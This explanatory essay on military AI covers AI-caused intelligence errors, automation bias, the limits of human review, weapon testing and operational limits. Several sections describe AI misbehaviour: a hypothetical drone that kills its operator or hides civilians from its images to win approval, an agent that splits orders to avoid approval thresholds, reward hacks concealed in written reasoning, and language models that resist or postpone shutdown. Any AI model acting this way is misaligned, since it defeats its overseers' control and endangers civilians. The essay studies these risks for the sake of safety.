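The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Anyone reading an answer in a chat window knows a chatbot wrote it, but a standard report looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. Schuler (2026) makes a similar point about the familiar format in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

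Having more officers review such a report doesn't help much if they all read the same page. Suppose 100 false reports go past three officers, each of whom catches half of the errors that reach them. If all the errors are equally easy to catch, about 12 reports get through. But suppose 60 of the reports look sound and could be identified as false only by checking the original intercepts. If nobody checks the intercepts, those 60 get through along with about five of the others, and adding more officers won't bring the total below 60.

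The whole story rests on people CNN did not name, and some parts have more of them behind them than others:

| Claim | CNN's anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One |

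The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either. Other outlets' accounts repeat CNN's, so they don't confirm it independently. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no public information on which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party.

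If the source who spoke of similar errors is right, more are likely at the current scale of use. The Pentagon has said that over 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million (a hypothetical rate) put a false finding into a formal report, tens of reports would already contain one.

### The school in Minab

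On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Arab News reports at least 168 deaths.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and targeting staff later missed the note. Others reviewed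 the building in the following years but did not update the main database either, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The site was therefore still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026, and it went into the Maven Smart System with the other potential targets.

The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Zee News also found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself.

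Palantir's defence and the officials' criticism can both be right. The record was wrong before it reached Maven, and staff working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. The software seems to have added a false belief that something was checking the record.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

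The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike or disclosed whether it used AI in it, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. The officials said the investigators' report had been nearly complete for months by September. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, while its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Without waiting for the report, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike, and another on the same day, were war crimes, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported. The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to do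 everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

A person can make the final decision about a target and still rely too heavily on software in making it. Cooper has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former CIA director similarly told a conference that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab with help from AI. NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) presents the former director's remark as a rejection of the reports that staff relied too much on AI, but the remark is compatible with those reports.

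### Why people trust a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make people follow bad advice, as the analyst did with the chatbot's answer. It can also make them overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as the officials say happened at Minab.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments in front of them showed it was wrong and they had been told those instruments were always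 right.

In a more recent experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues gave people control of a simulated armed drone. Participants briefly saw pictures of possible targets, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

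The participants were not trained soldiers, and no lives were at stake. The task was also hard by design, and they could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory. The 1999 result is in some ways more troubling, because many of those students ignored reliable evidence that they could see.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. If software is right about targets 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 85% of the time, the officer will make fewer mistakes by always agreeing with the software than by always relying on their own judgement. But if the officer always agrees, the approval step catches none of the software's five errors in every 100 proposals.

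Officers can also learn the same habit from experience. If 1% of proposals are wrong, an officer who checks 50 of them thoroughly has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. After a few weeks of this, checking will feel like a waste of time. The Patriot crews learned the habit in training, because the army taught them to trust their system. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, CNN's sources described pressure on analysts to work faster with AI, and several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that people remain responsible for mistakes made with AI but may feel less responsible, and so become more willing to use force.

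### Under five minutes for each target

Arab News reported that, with the help of AI, Israel's output of proposed targets rose from roughly 50 a year to a peak of 100 a day. An officer who reviewed 100 proposals in an eight-hour shift, without a break, would have 4.8 minutes for each. At the old rate, a single reviewer could have spent a week on each target, though Israel presumably has more than one reviewer.

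Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, enough time to find a recent satellite picture, search a second database and telephone the analyst who wrote the entry. The officer can do 16 such checks in a shift. If five of the 100 proposals are wrong and the officer picks 16 at random, the officer will on average check fewer than one of the five.

A better plan is to skim every proposal for two minutes and use the remaining 280 minutes for nine full checks on the most doubtful ones. This works only if the wrong proposals look doubtful. The entry for the Minab school, as far as anyone has reported, looked like an ordinary military site, and so it might well have passed the skim. (A glance at a current picture could have helped, but several of the commercial models in the Vals test had current pictures of Minab and marked the school anyway.)

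In general, if *n* officers each work *m* minutes, and there are *N* proposals that each take *c* minutes to check, the share they can check properly is

*nm*/(*Nc*),

up to a maximum of 1. Targeting software raises *N*. Unless it also lowers *c*, or the army raises *n*, the share falls. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The hours saved could have gone into checking, but the order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets as well.

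US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but this rate is a poor measure of the review, because staff had prepared targets beforehand and many people worked on them. Checking 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours. Central Command's old civilian-harm team of ten could have done that in just over six working days, while the one person left would have needed more than 62. A full civilian-harm review probably takes longer than half an hour per target, since it can include mapping the area and looking for less risky ways to strike. Even so, a few thousand hours is not much work for a military planning a war, so the shortage of checking was at least partly a choice.

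Software can also lower *c*. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This seems a real improvement, but it could also strengthen the belief that caused trouble before. Staff who expected Maven to catch stale data now have a better reason to expect it, so they will have less reason to look for what it misses.

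### Approving an action without knowing its aim

Even with more time, an officer can check all the facts in a proposal and still misunderstand its purpose. The News International's *AI warfare* reports that some scholars, whom it does not name, call this the intention gap, where a person approves an action without being able to foresee the system's goal.

Suppose planning software proposes destroying the northern of two bridges. The officer confirms that the location is right, that the enemy uses the bridge and that no civilians are near it, and approves the strike to slow the enemy's advance. But the designers scored the software on the number of vehicles destroyed. It ranked this strike highest because all traffic would then have to use the southern bridge, where a long queue would make an easy target the next day. Families fleeing the fighting would be in that queue too. The officer's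 checks were accurate but did not reveal this danger, because the proposal did not mention the next day's attack.

An officer can be right to approve a strike without knowing how the drone chose its target. If one drone has learned to attack enemy lorries and another has learned to attack any lorry near a bridge, both may send the officer the same picture of an enemy lorry near a bridge. The officer would be right to approve both requests, but could not tell from them which drone will later propose attacking a civilian lorry carrying flour.

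Commanders can't see into a subordinate's mind either, but they can ask a captain why the northern bridge matters, and the captain has had similar training and knows to take refugees into account without being told. Software can also give reasons, particularly if it includes a language model, but those reasons may be incomplete. For example, the written reasoning of the models trained by Hu and colleagues concealed many of their hacks.

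Neither the ship nor the school is known to be a case of the intention gap. The analyst wanted to know what the ship was carrying and got a wrong answer, and the targeting staff had a wrong record of a building. The argument for the gap is that systems in experiments have learned goals their designers did not intend, and that even developers can't fully trace how a large neural network reaches its output. The gap matters most for software that plans several steps ahead, and much less for software that only puts a box around a vehicle.

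### Two false alarms that people stopped

Human review did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship. It came late, but the officials found the mistake by checking the underlying intelligence instead of rereading the report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that they halted the operation before anything happened on the water. Nobody has reported what made them look more closely. Boarding a Chinese ship could start a conflict with a nuclear power, so the plan presumably got more attention than one entry in a list of a thousand targets would.

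In the best-known example, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was supposed to pass the alert on as a confirmed attack. He refused because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

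Petrov's reasoning fits the earlier arithmetic on false alarms. To use invented numbers, if he thought a real attack and a false alarm equally likely before he looked at the details, and if only one real attack in 100 but half of all false alarms would show so few missiles, then the chance that this alarm was real was 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%. Knowledge from outside the system about what a real attack should look like could therefore outweigh the system's confident warning.

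Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike. He may have, but this is hard to know because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. Petrov did not expect them to act as a further check. He thought that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

Petrov caught the error even though he had only minutes. He had independent grounds for doubt and was willing to break protocol by acting on them. The officials in the ship case could compare the report with the original intelligence, and they could call off the boarding without anyone dying if they were wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little separate evidence and believed they might die if they waited.

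A rushed reviewer with 100 targets may have none of these advantages. The evidence on screen comes from the same database as the proposal, and the reviewer must explain any rejection to a commander who wants the list finished. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reported that a source familiar with current US policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. US officials also said there is no single standard for verifying the output of AI tools.

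These cases cannot show how often review works. A false alarm that somebody catches can attract interest years later, and a strike on a school is hard to hide. But if an officer approves a strike on the wrong lorry on an empty road, the strike may be recorded as a success.

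## Could a weapon system come to work against its own operators?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that killed its operator in a simulation. In his account, the Air Force was training the drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for each site, but the operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders (DefenseScoop, *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*).

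None of this had happened, even in simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, had written that "one simulated test saw" the drone attack its operator (quoted in Willison, 2023). News outlets repeated this as fact, including PC Gamer, whose *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* is a corrected version of its original article. On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see it.

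### What a veto costs in points

Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator vetoes 30% of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it earns an average of 7 points per site, compared with 10 without the veto. Over 20 sites, killing the operator would gain it 60 points, so a 50-point penalty for doing so would not deter it. A 100-point penalty would, but it would not stop the drone from destroying the tower.

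The drone has this incentive only because a vetoed strike scores nothing. If the designers also gave it 10 points for holding fire when told to, it would score 10 per site whether or not the operator vetoed the strike. But if each strike also lost a point for the ammunition it used, a strike would score 9 and a veto 10, so the drone would score highest by proposing targets the operator was sure to reject.

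The drone's incentive to attack its operator also depends on whether it can fire when the operator is silent. Hamilton's drone apparently had a human on the loop, so it could fire unless the operator vetoed the strike. With a human in the loop, it would need approval for each strike, and killing the operator or destroying the tower would cut its score from 7 points per site to zero. It would still gain from getting more approvals. If it learned to send pictures that left out nearby civilian vehicles, and vetoes fell from 30% to 10%, it would score 9 points per site without harming its operator.

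### Why present guidance software could not do it

To act on the incentive, a drone would have to connect the vetoes with a particular person or tower and have some way of attacking them. The computer on the Lupynis drone can do neither, because its camera images do not show that someone several kilometres behind it can call off the attack, and its software does not compare long-term plans. The drone could still hit its own side by mistaking a friendly lorry for an enemy one, but vetoing often would not make an operator more likely to be hit this way.

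The drone would also have to discover during training that attacking its operator stopped the vetoes. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a program has tried, so somebody would have had to build the operator into the simulator as an object that a missile could destroy, and make the vetoes stop when it was hit. Even then, if one flight in a million hit the operator by chance, 100,000 training flights would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one hit.

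Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the story could have happened as described. Scharre was also sceptical, saying that programs trained by reinforcement learning often do surprising things, but rarely because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controller. More often they take their instructions literally, like a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell to avoid losing.

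A language-model agent comes closer to meeting these conditions. It has learned from text about supervisors and approval rules, so it doesn't have to discover by chance that it could avoid them. Bengio and colleagues note that the danger also depends on where people deploy a system, including what it can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to purchasing software could split a large order into several, each small enough not to need an officer's approval.

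### A machine that is unsure what people want

For Hamilton's drone, a veto only means losing points. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can learn from a veto, because its goal is to benefit a human but it is unsure which actions would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

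Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth zero. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Say the robot thinks a strike has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 points on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human stops all the bad strikes. The robot therefore gains 3 points by leaving its off switch alone. In general, it gains

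Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0)},

which is the expected benefit of the good actions or the expected harm of the bad ones, whichever is smaller. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The human vetoes 30% of strikes here, just as in the earlier calculation, but now the vetoes raise the robot's expected score.

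### When the machine stops deferring

The result fails if the robot is certain of its goal and the human sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that is certain every strike is worth 10 points has nothing to learn from the human, and it loses points whenever the human mistakenly vetoes a strike. A drone that earns a fixed 10 points per site is in this position because its score treats every site as worth striking.

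Even a robot that is unsure whether to act has reason to wait for a human's decision only if the human is reasonably competent. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e* points and acting at once is worth 4, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. If an officer approves everything, waiting is also worth 4 points, so the robot has no reason to keep the approval step.

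The harm from delay can also outweigh the benefit of asking. If waiting loses the robot more than 3 points in this example, as it might when a missile is approaching, the robot does better to act without asking. If it can learn from another source what the human wants, it may disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

The human may also know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has found a program for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the program was written for the old or the new operating system, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. Both combinations of program and computer are equally likely to match or not, with these results:

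| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes only on the new system, which earns 1 point on average. They average 1.75 points if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program. Even though the assistant shares the user's goal and the user is perfectly rational, their best plan is sometimes for the assistant to act without asking. A drone that can see the lorries on the bridge and an officer who has read the email about the flour would face a similar problem if jamming limited their communication to a yes or a no. Garber and colleagues proved that telling the human more can sometimes make the machine defer less, so better information does not reliably solve the problem.

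All of this assumes that designers can build a machine whose goal is to benefit its user, which is the hard part. They also can't just make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Do language models resist being stopped?

Some language models carry on after an order to stop, though how often depends heavily on how clear the order is. Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models, and the three most capable resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. Asking them to allow it cut the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises these results and a reply from Google DeepMind researchers, who found that clearer instructions eliminated the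 resistance in three leading models. This suggests the models were confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

Confusion may not fully explain why models resist shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models in the tests by Schlatter and colleagues resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which rank above the user's, so a model that followed the highest-ranking instruction should have resisted less.

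A model may also doubt that an order is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ordered seven models to stop in the middle of programming work and gave them a way to check who had sent the order. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on any type of work, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Qwen's rate on that type of work was 47.5% when it had no way to check the order, and Fable 5's was 23.0%.

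Some models confirmed that the order was genuine and still didn't stop, often because they put the task first or said it was nearly finished. In conversations taken from real developers' work, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the order. That figure overstates the models' defiance, because in nearly a fifth of all failures in those conversations the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone stopping.

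Obeying too readily is also dangerous. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in data the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. An enemy could shut down a weapon that accepted any stop order. If the weapon required proof that an order was genuine, however, it might ignore its own operator when jamming garbled the message.

In 2025 simulations by Xu and colleagues, language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). These are the closest results to military command, but they come from role-played crises and have the same limits as Payne's games.

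On balance, the evidence points more to unclear orders and a tendency to finish the task than to a drive to survive. The distinction matters to engineers, who can fix confusion with clearer, verifiable orders, but it would matter much less to people threatened by a weapon that had missed its order to stop. The tests by Biyani and colleagues also do not rule out a subtler problem. They began only once the order to stop had arrived, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would have scored perfectly.

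### Is avoiding interference useful for almost any goal?

A machine can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, since it can't win at chess while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012, arguing that many intelligent machines would probably pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

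*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) applies the argument to human vetoes. If people intervene with probability *v* and each intervention lowers the machine's score by *L* on average, the veto lowers its expected score by *d* = *vL*. For Hamilton's drone this is 0.3 × 10, or 3 points per site. A machine with a settled goal that doesn't depend on the welfare of the people holding the veto has some reason to reduce *d*, whatever the goal is.

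Clark stresses that this incentive doesn't predict what the machine will do. Over ten sites, the veto reduces the drone's score from a possible 100 points to 70. If the drone attacks its operator, it scores 100 with probability *q*, and otherwise somebody shuts it down and it scores zero. Attacking therefore gives it a higher expected score than obeying only if *q* is above 0.7. If the drone also relied on its operators for fuel and missiles worth more than 30 points to it, even an attack that was certain to succeed would leave it worse off. Clark notes that employees and companies hardly ever remove the people they answer to, but often make themselves indispensable or control what those people know. The drone that left civilian vehicles out of its pictures was controlling what its operators knew.

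Critics doubt that the incentive is a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but that doesn't mean they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. A request can also change what an agent prefers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when asked.

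Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. They proved that in certain environments most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, and being shut down closes off every option. Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland. Either the danger is easy to remove, or counting reward functions reveals little about what a trained machine will do.

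This is a strong objection to the theorems, but it doesn't rule out a smaller danger. Thorstad mainly disputes that machines would permanently disempower humanity, and he accepts that some of today's models resist shutdown in some situations. A weapon could kill people by ignoring a single order to hold fire. The comparison with the bank also fits a language model, which has learned about many human values from text, better than it fits a drone trained on one score. If that drone could work out how to silence its operator, it would have no other values to stop it unless its designers had included them in the score.

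## Which tests and limits catch unforeseen behaviour before it does harm?

Tests and limits can together find many common failures and contain some rare ones, but no single test or limit catches every kind of unforeseen behaviour. Before a system enters service, its makers can check its goal, run it in simulation and try it on real equipment. Once it is in service, an army can restrict where and for how long it works, watch what it does and withdraw it.

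### Checking the goal

Designers can catch a badly stated goal before they train the system. They write down some possible outcomes, ask a commander to rank them, and compare that ranking with the scores their reward function would give. For example, the imagined air-defence network earns a point for each drone it shoots down. In one outcome, it shoots down five drones before an air strike destroys the enemy's launch site. In another, it shoots down 60 and the site is still launching more. The commander prefers the first outcome, but it earns 5 points and the second earns 60, so the designers need to change the reward.

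This comparison covers only the outcomes that somebody lists, and the StarCraft researchers probably wouldn't have thought to list a team winning by leaving the battlefield. A program can extend the list by searching for behaviour that earns a high reward but does badly on a separate measure, such as the number of launch sites still working. Checking the goal doesn't help when a drone has no information about the lorries carrying flour, or when a program learns the wrong goal from a sound reward, as in CoinRun.

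### Simulation

Simulation gives a system thousands of chances to find an exploit and lets testers stage situations that would be too dangerous or expensive in real life. It can also reveal feedback loops if it includes everything the loop passes through. A depot's agent might look steady when tested alone, but testing it together with the unit and factory would show the bullwhip effect.

The same applies to the two navies. Side A's testers could try their boats, whose multiplier is 0.9, against opponents with multipliers of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, as well as against copies of the same boats. The exchange would die out against the first two opponents and grow against the others. The testers still wouldn't know which opponent the boats would meet, but they would know roughly how high its multiplier has to be for the exchange to grow.

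A simulator can't reveal a problem that depends on something its builders left out. For example, if no simulated lorry has a painted roof, running more simulations won't show how a drone would respond to a lorry with one.

### From the simulator to a real jet

The AI pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials flew only in a simulator. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School later put AI pilots into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and in 2023 flew it against crewed F-16s. The first dogfight between an AI and a human pilot took place less than a year after the team installed the software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

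Safety pilots on board could turn off the AI with a switch that worked independently of it. The team tested defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The switch would have been of little use at that range, so the crews also relied on what they had learned from the gentler flights. They never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

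Kohler wrote for the Air Force about its own programme, but the flights are still good evidence that a learned program can control a real fighter safely under supervision. They are much weaker evidence that it would choose the right target, because the pilots knew who the opponent was. An uncrewed jet would also have no safety pilot, and jamming could cut off a ground operator doing that job.

A newer project, Have Remy, tested whether AI pilots trained in simple simulations could evade missiles in a real aircraft. The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin ran it during 2025, according to the aviation magazine Aerospace America. Lockheed built dozens of AI agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, on the theory that an agent that has coped with many slightly wrong versions of the world will also cope with the real one. The best agents moved on to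 increasingly realistic simulations. In the last of these, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air.

At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights in the X-62A. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits. The agents mostly flew as expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. James Wang, an engineer on board, called his flight "extremely nauseating".

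That manoeuvre might be fine for an uncrewed jet, but it shows why the staged approach is useful, because the crew saw an unfamiliar tactic while they could still take over. Three participants said that the agents' skills had carried over from simulation to flight, which was what the project set out to test. But the missiles were simulated even in the live flights. If the software misrepresented how a real missile behaves, the flights would not have exposed the error.

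### Boats that stopped and a drone that started a fire

Other live trials have gone worse. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and personnel were towing them to shore until nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes it. In a follow-up report, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

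Idling becomes a hazard when a dozen boats do it at once among other ships, even though it looks like a sensible response for one boat that receives an instruction it can't accept. A trial with a single boat might well have missed this hazard. In another Navy test off California that July, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

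In August 2025 an interceptor drone from Anduril's counter-drone system crashed during a test and caused a 22-acre fire. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* places the fire in Oregon, while Sherwood News says it was in California. Neither article explains the crash, so it may have been an ordinary malfunction. Reuters reported that two of the company's Altius drones also crashed in Air Force tests that November.

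Anduril replied that it develops technology by failing often and then refining the work. "We do fail… a lot," the company wrote. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that this is what happens to a company that disrupts an industry and that others were looking for ways to knock it down.

The first reply is a good one for trials. A fault that strands boats in an exercise does much less harm than the same fault in a war, and a developer whose trials never fail is probably not testing hard enough. But a failed trial is only reassuring if the company finds the cause, fixes it and repeats the trial. The reply also doesn't cover failures in combat. Reuters reported setbacks for Anduril's Ghost drone in Ukraine. According to The Daily Upside, soldiers there found that it struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation.

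### Why rare failures get through

Even a perfect record in trials says little about rare failures. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. They can't claim a much lower rate, because a weapon that failed once in 200 uses would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time.

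As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record is about 3/*n*:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to about | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The first row matches the number of X-62A test flights, but it overstates how much those flights show about the final software, because the team kept changing the software between flights. If testers see one failure, they need about 470 trials in total, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit.

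No air force will fly 300,000 live trials of each new version. A simulation can run that many, but the results apply only to the simulated world.

Testers can make better use of a small number of trials by staging the situations that people are worried about. Suppose a drone attacks half of the aid lorries it meets, but only one mission in 500 involves an aid lorry. Its overall failure rate is then one in 1,000, and it has a 74% chance of passing 300 ordinary trials. If the testers put an aid lorry in front of it in five trials, its chance of passing all five is about 3%. Staging works only for dangers that somebody has imagined, so testers need advice from people who know the battlefield, including aid workers.

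### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

Because tests miss some failures, armies also limit what a weapon may do in use. Unlike tests, these limits can reduce the harm even when nobody knows the cause of the failure, but they also make the weapon less useful.

A limit on how long a weapon can search reduces the chance that conditions will change after the commander's last check. Suppose a commander sees no civilian vehicles on a stretch of road, but on average two an hour arrive at random. The chance that none has arrived is about 72% after ten minutes and 14% after an hour. A drone that must stop searching after ten minutes is much less likely to encounter a civilian the commander didn't know about than one that can search for an hour. But it will miss a rocket launcher that leaves its hiding place after 20 minutes, and the army would need six such drones, one after another, to watch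 the road for an hour.

Shrinking the search area has a similar effect. A square of 2 kilometres by 2 covers a quarter as much ground as one of 4 by 4 and, if people are evenly spread, contains a quarter as many civilians. But the enemy can escape by driving over the boundary. The limit also depends on the drone's navigation. If jamming throws off the drone's position estimate by 500 metres, it may attack outside its area while its log shows it inside.

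The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator, which means it must stop if jamming has cut the link to the operator.

Limits on the type of target work best when the target is easy to distinguish from anything civilian. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, according to Just Security. A lorry full of flour doesn't emit radar signals, so a Harpy is unlikely to mistake it for a target. But the enemy can turn its radars off, and an army that limited its AI-controlled weapons to attacking radars would need other weapons to attack tanks and soldiers. A limit on type also fails if the system misidentifies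 the target, as the Patriot's computer did with the Tornado.

US policy sets a narrower limit for semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators must select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. According to Just Security, it is unclear how broad such a group may be, though the directive's glossary excludes any general class of targets and any particular model of tank. The limit is harder to apply when the group changes. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones sets off to attack a tank formation that a patrol saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit something else.

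An army can also limit how many attacks a weapon makes before a person must renew permission, much as the spending cap stopped supply agents from placing huge orders. A drone that blows itself up can make only one attack. A gun with a limit of ten can make at most ten mistakes in a row, but if 30 enemy drones arrive at once, 20 of them get through. The fleet as a whole also needs a limit, because a thousand single-use drones with the same fault can make a thousand wrong attacks.

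### Watching a system and calling it back

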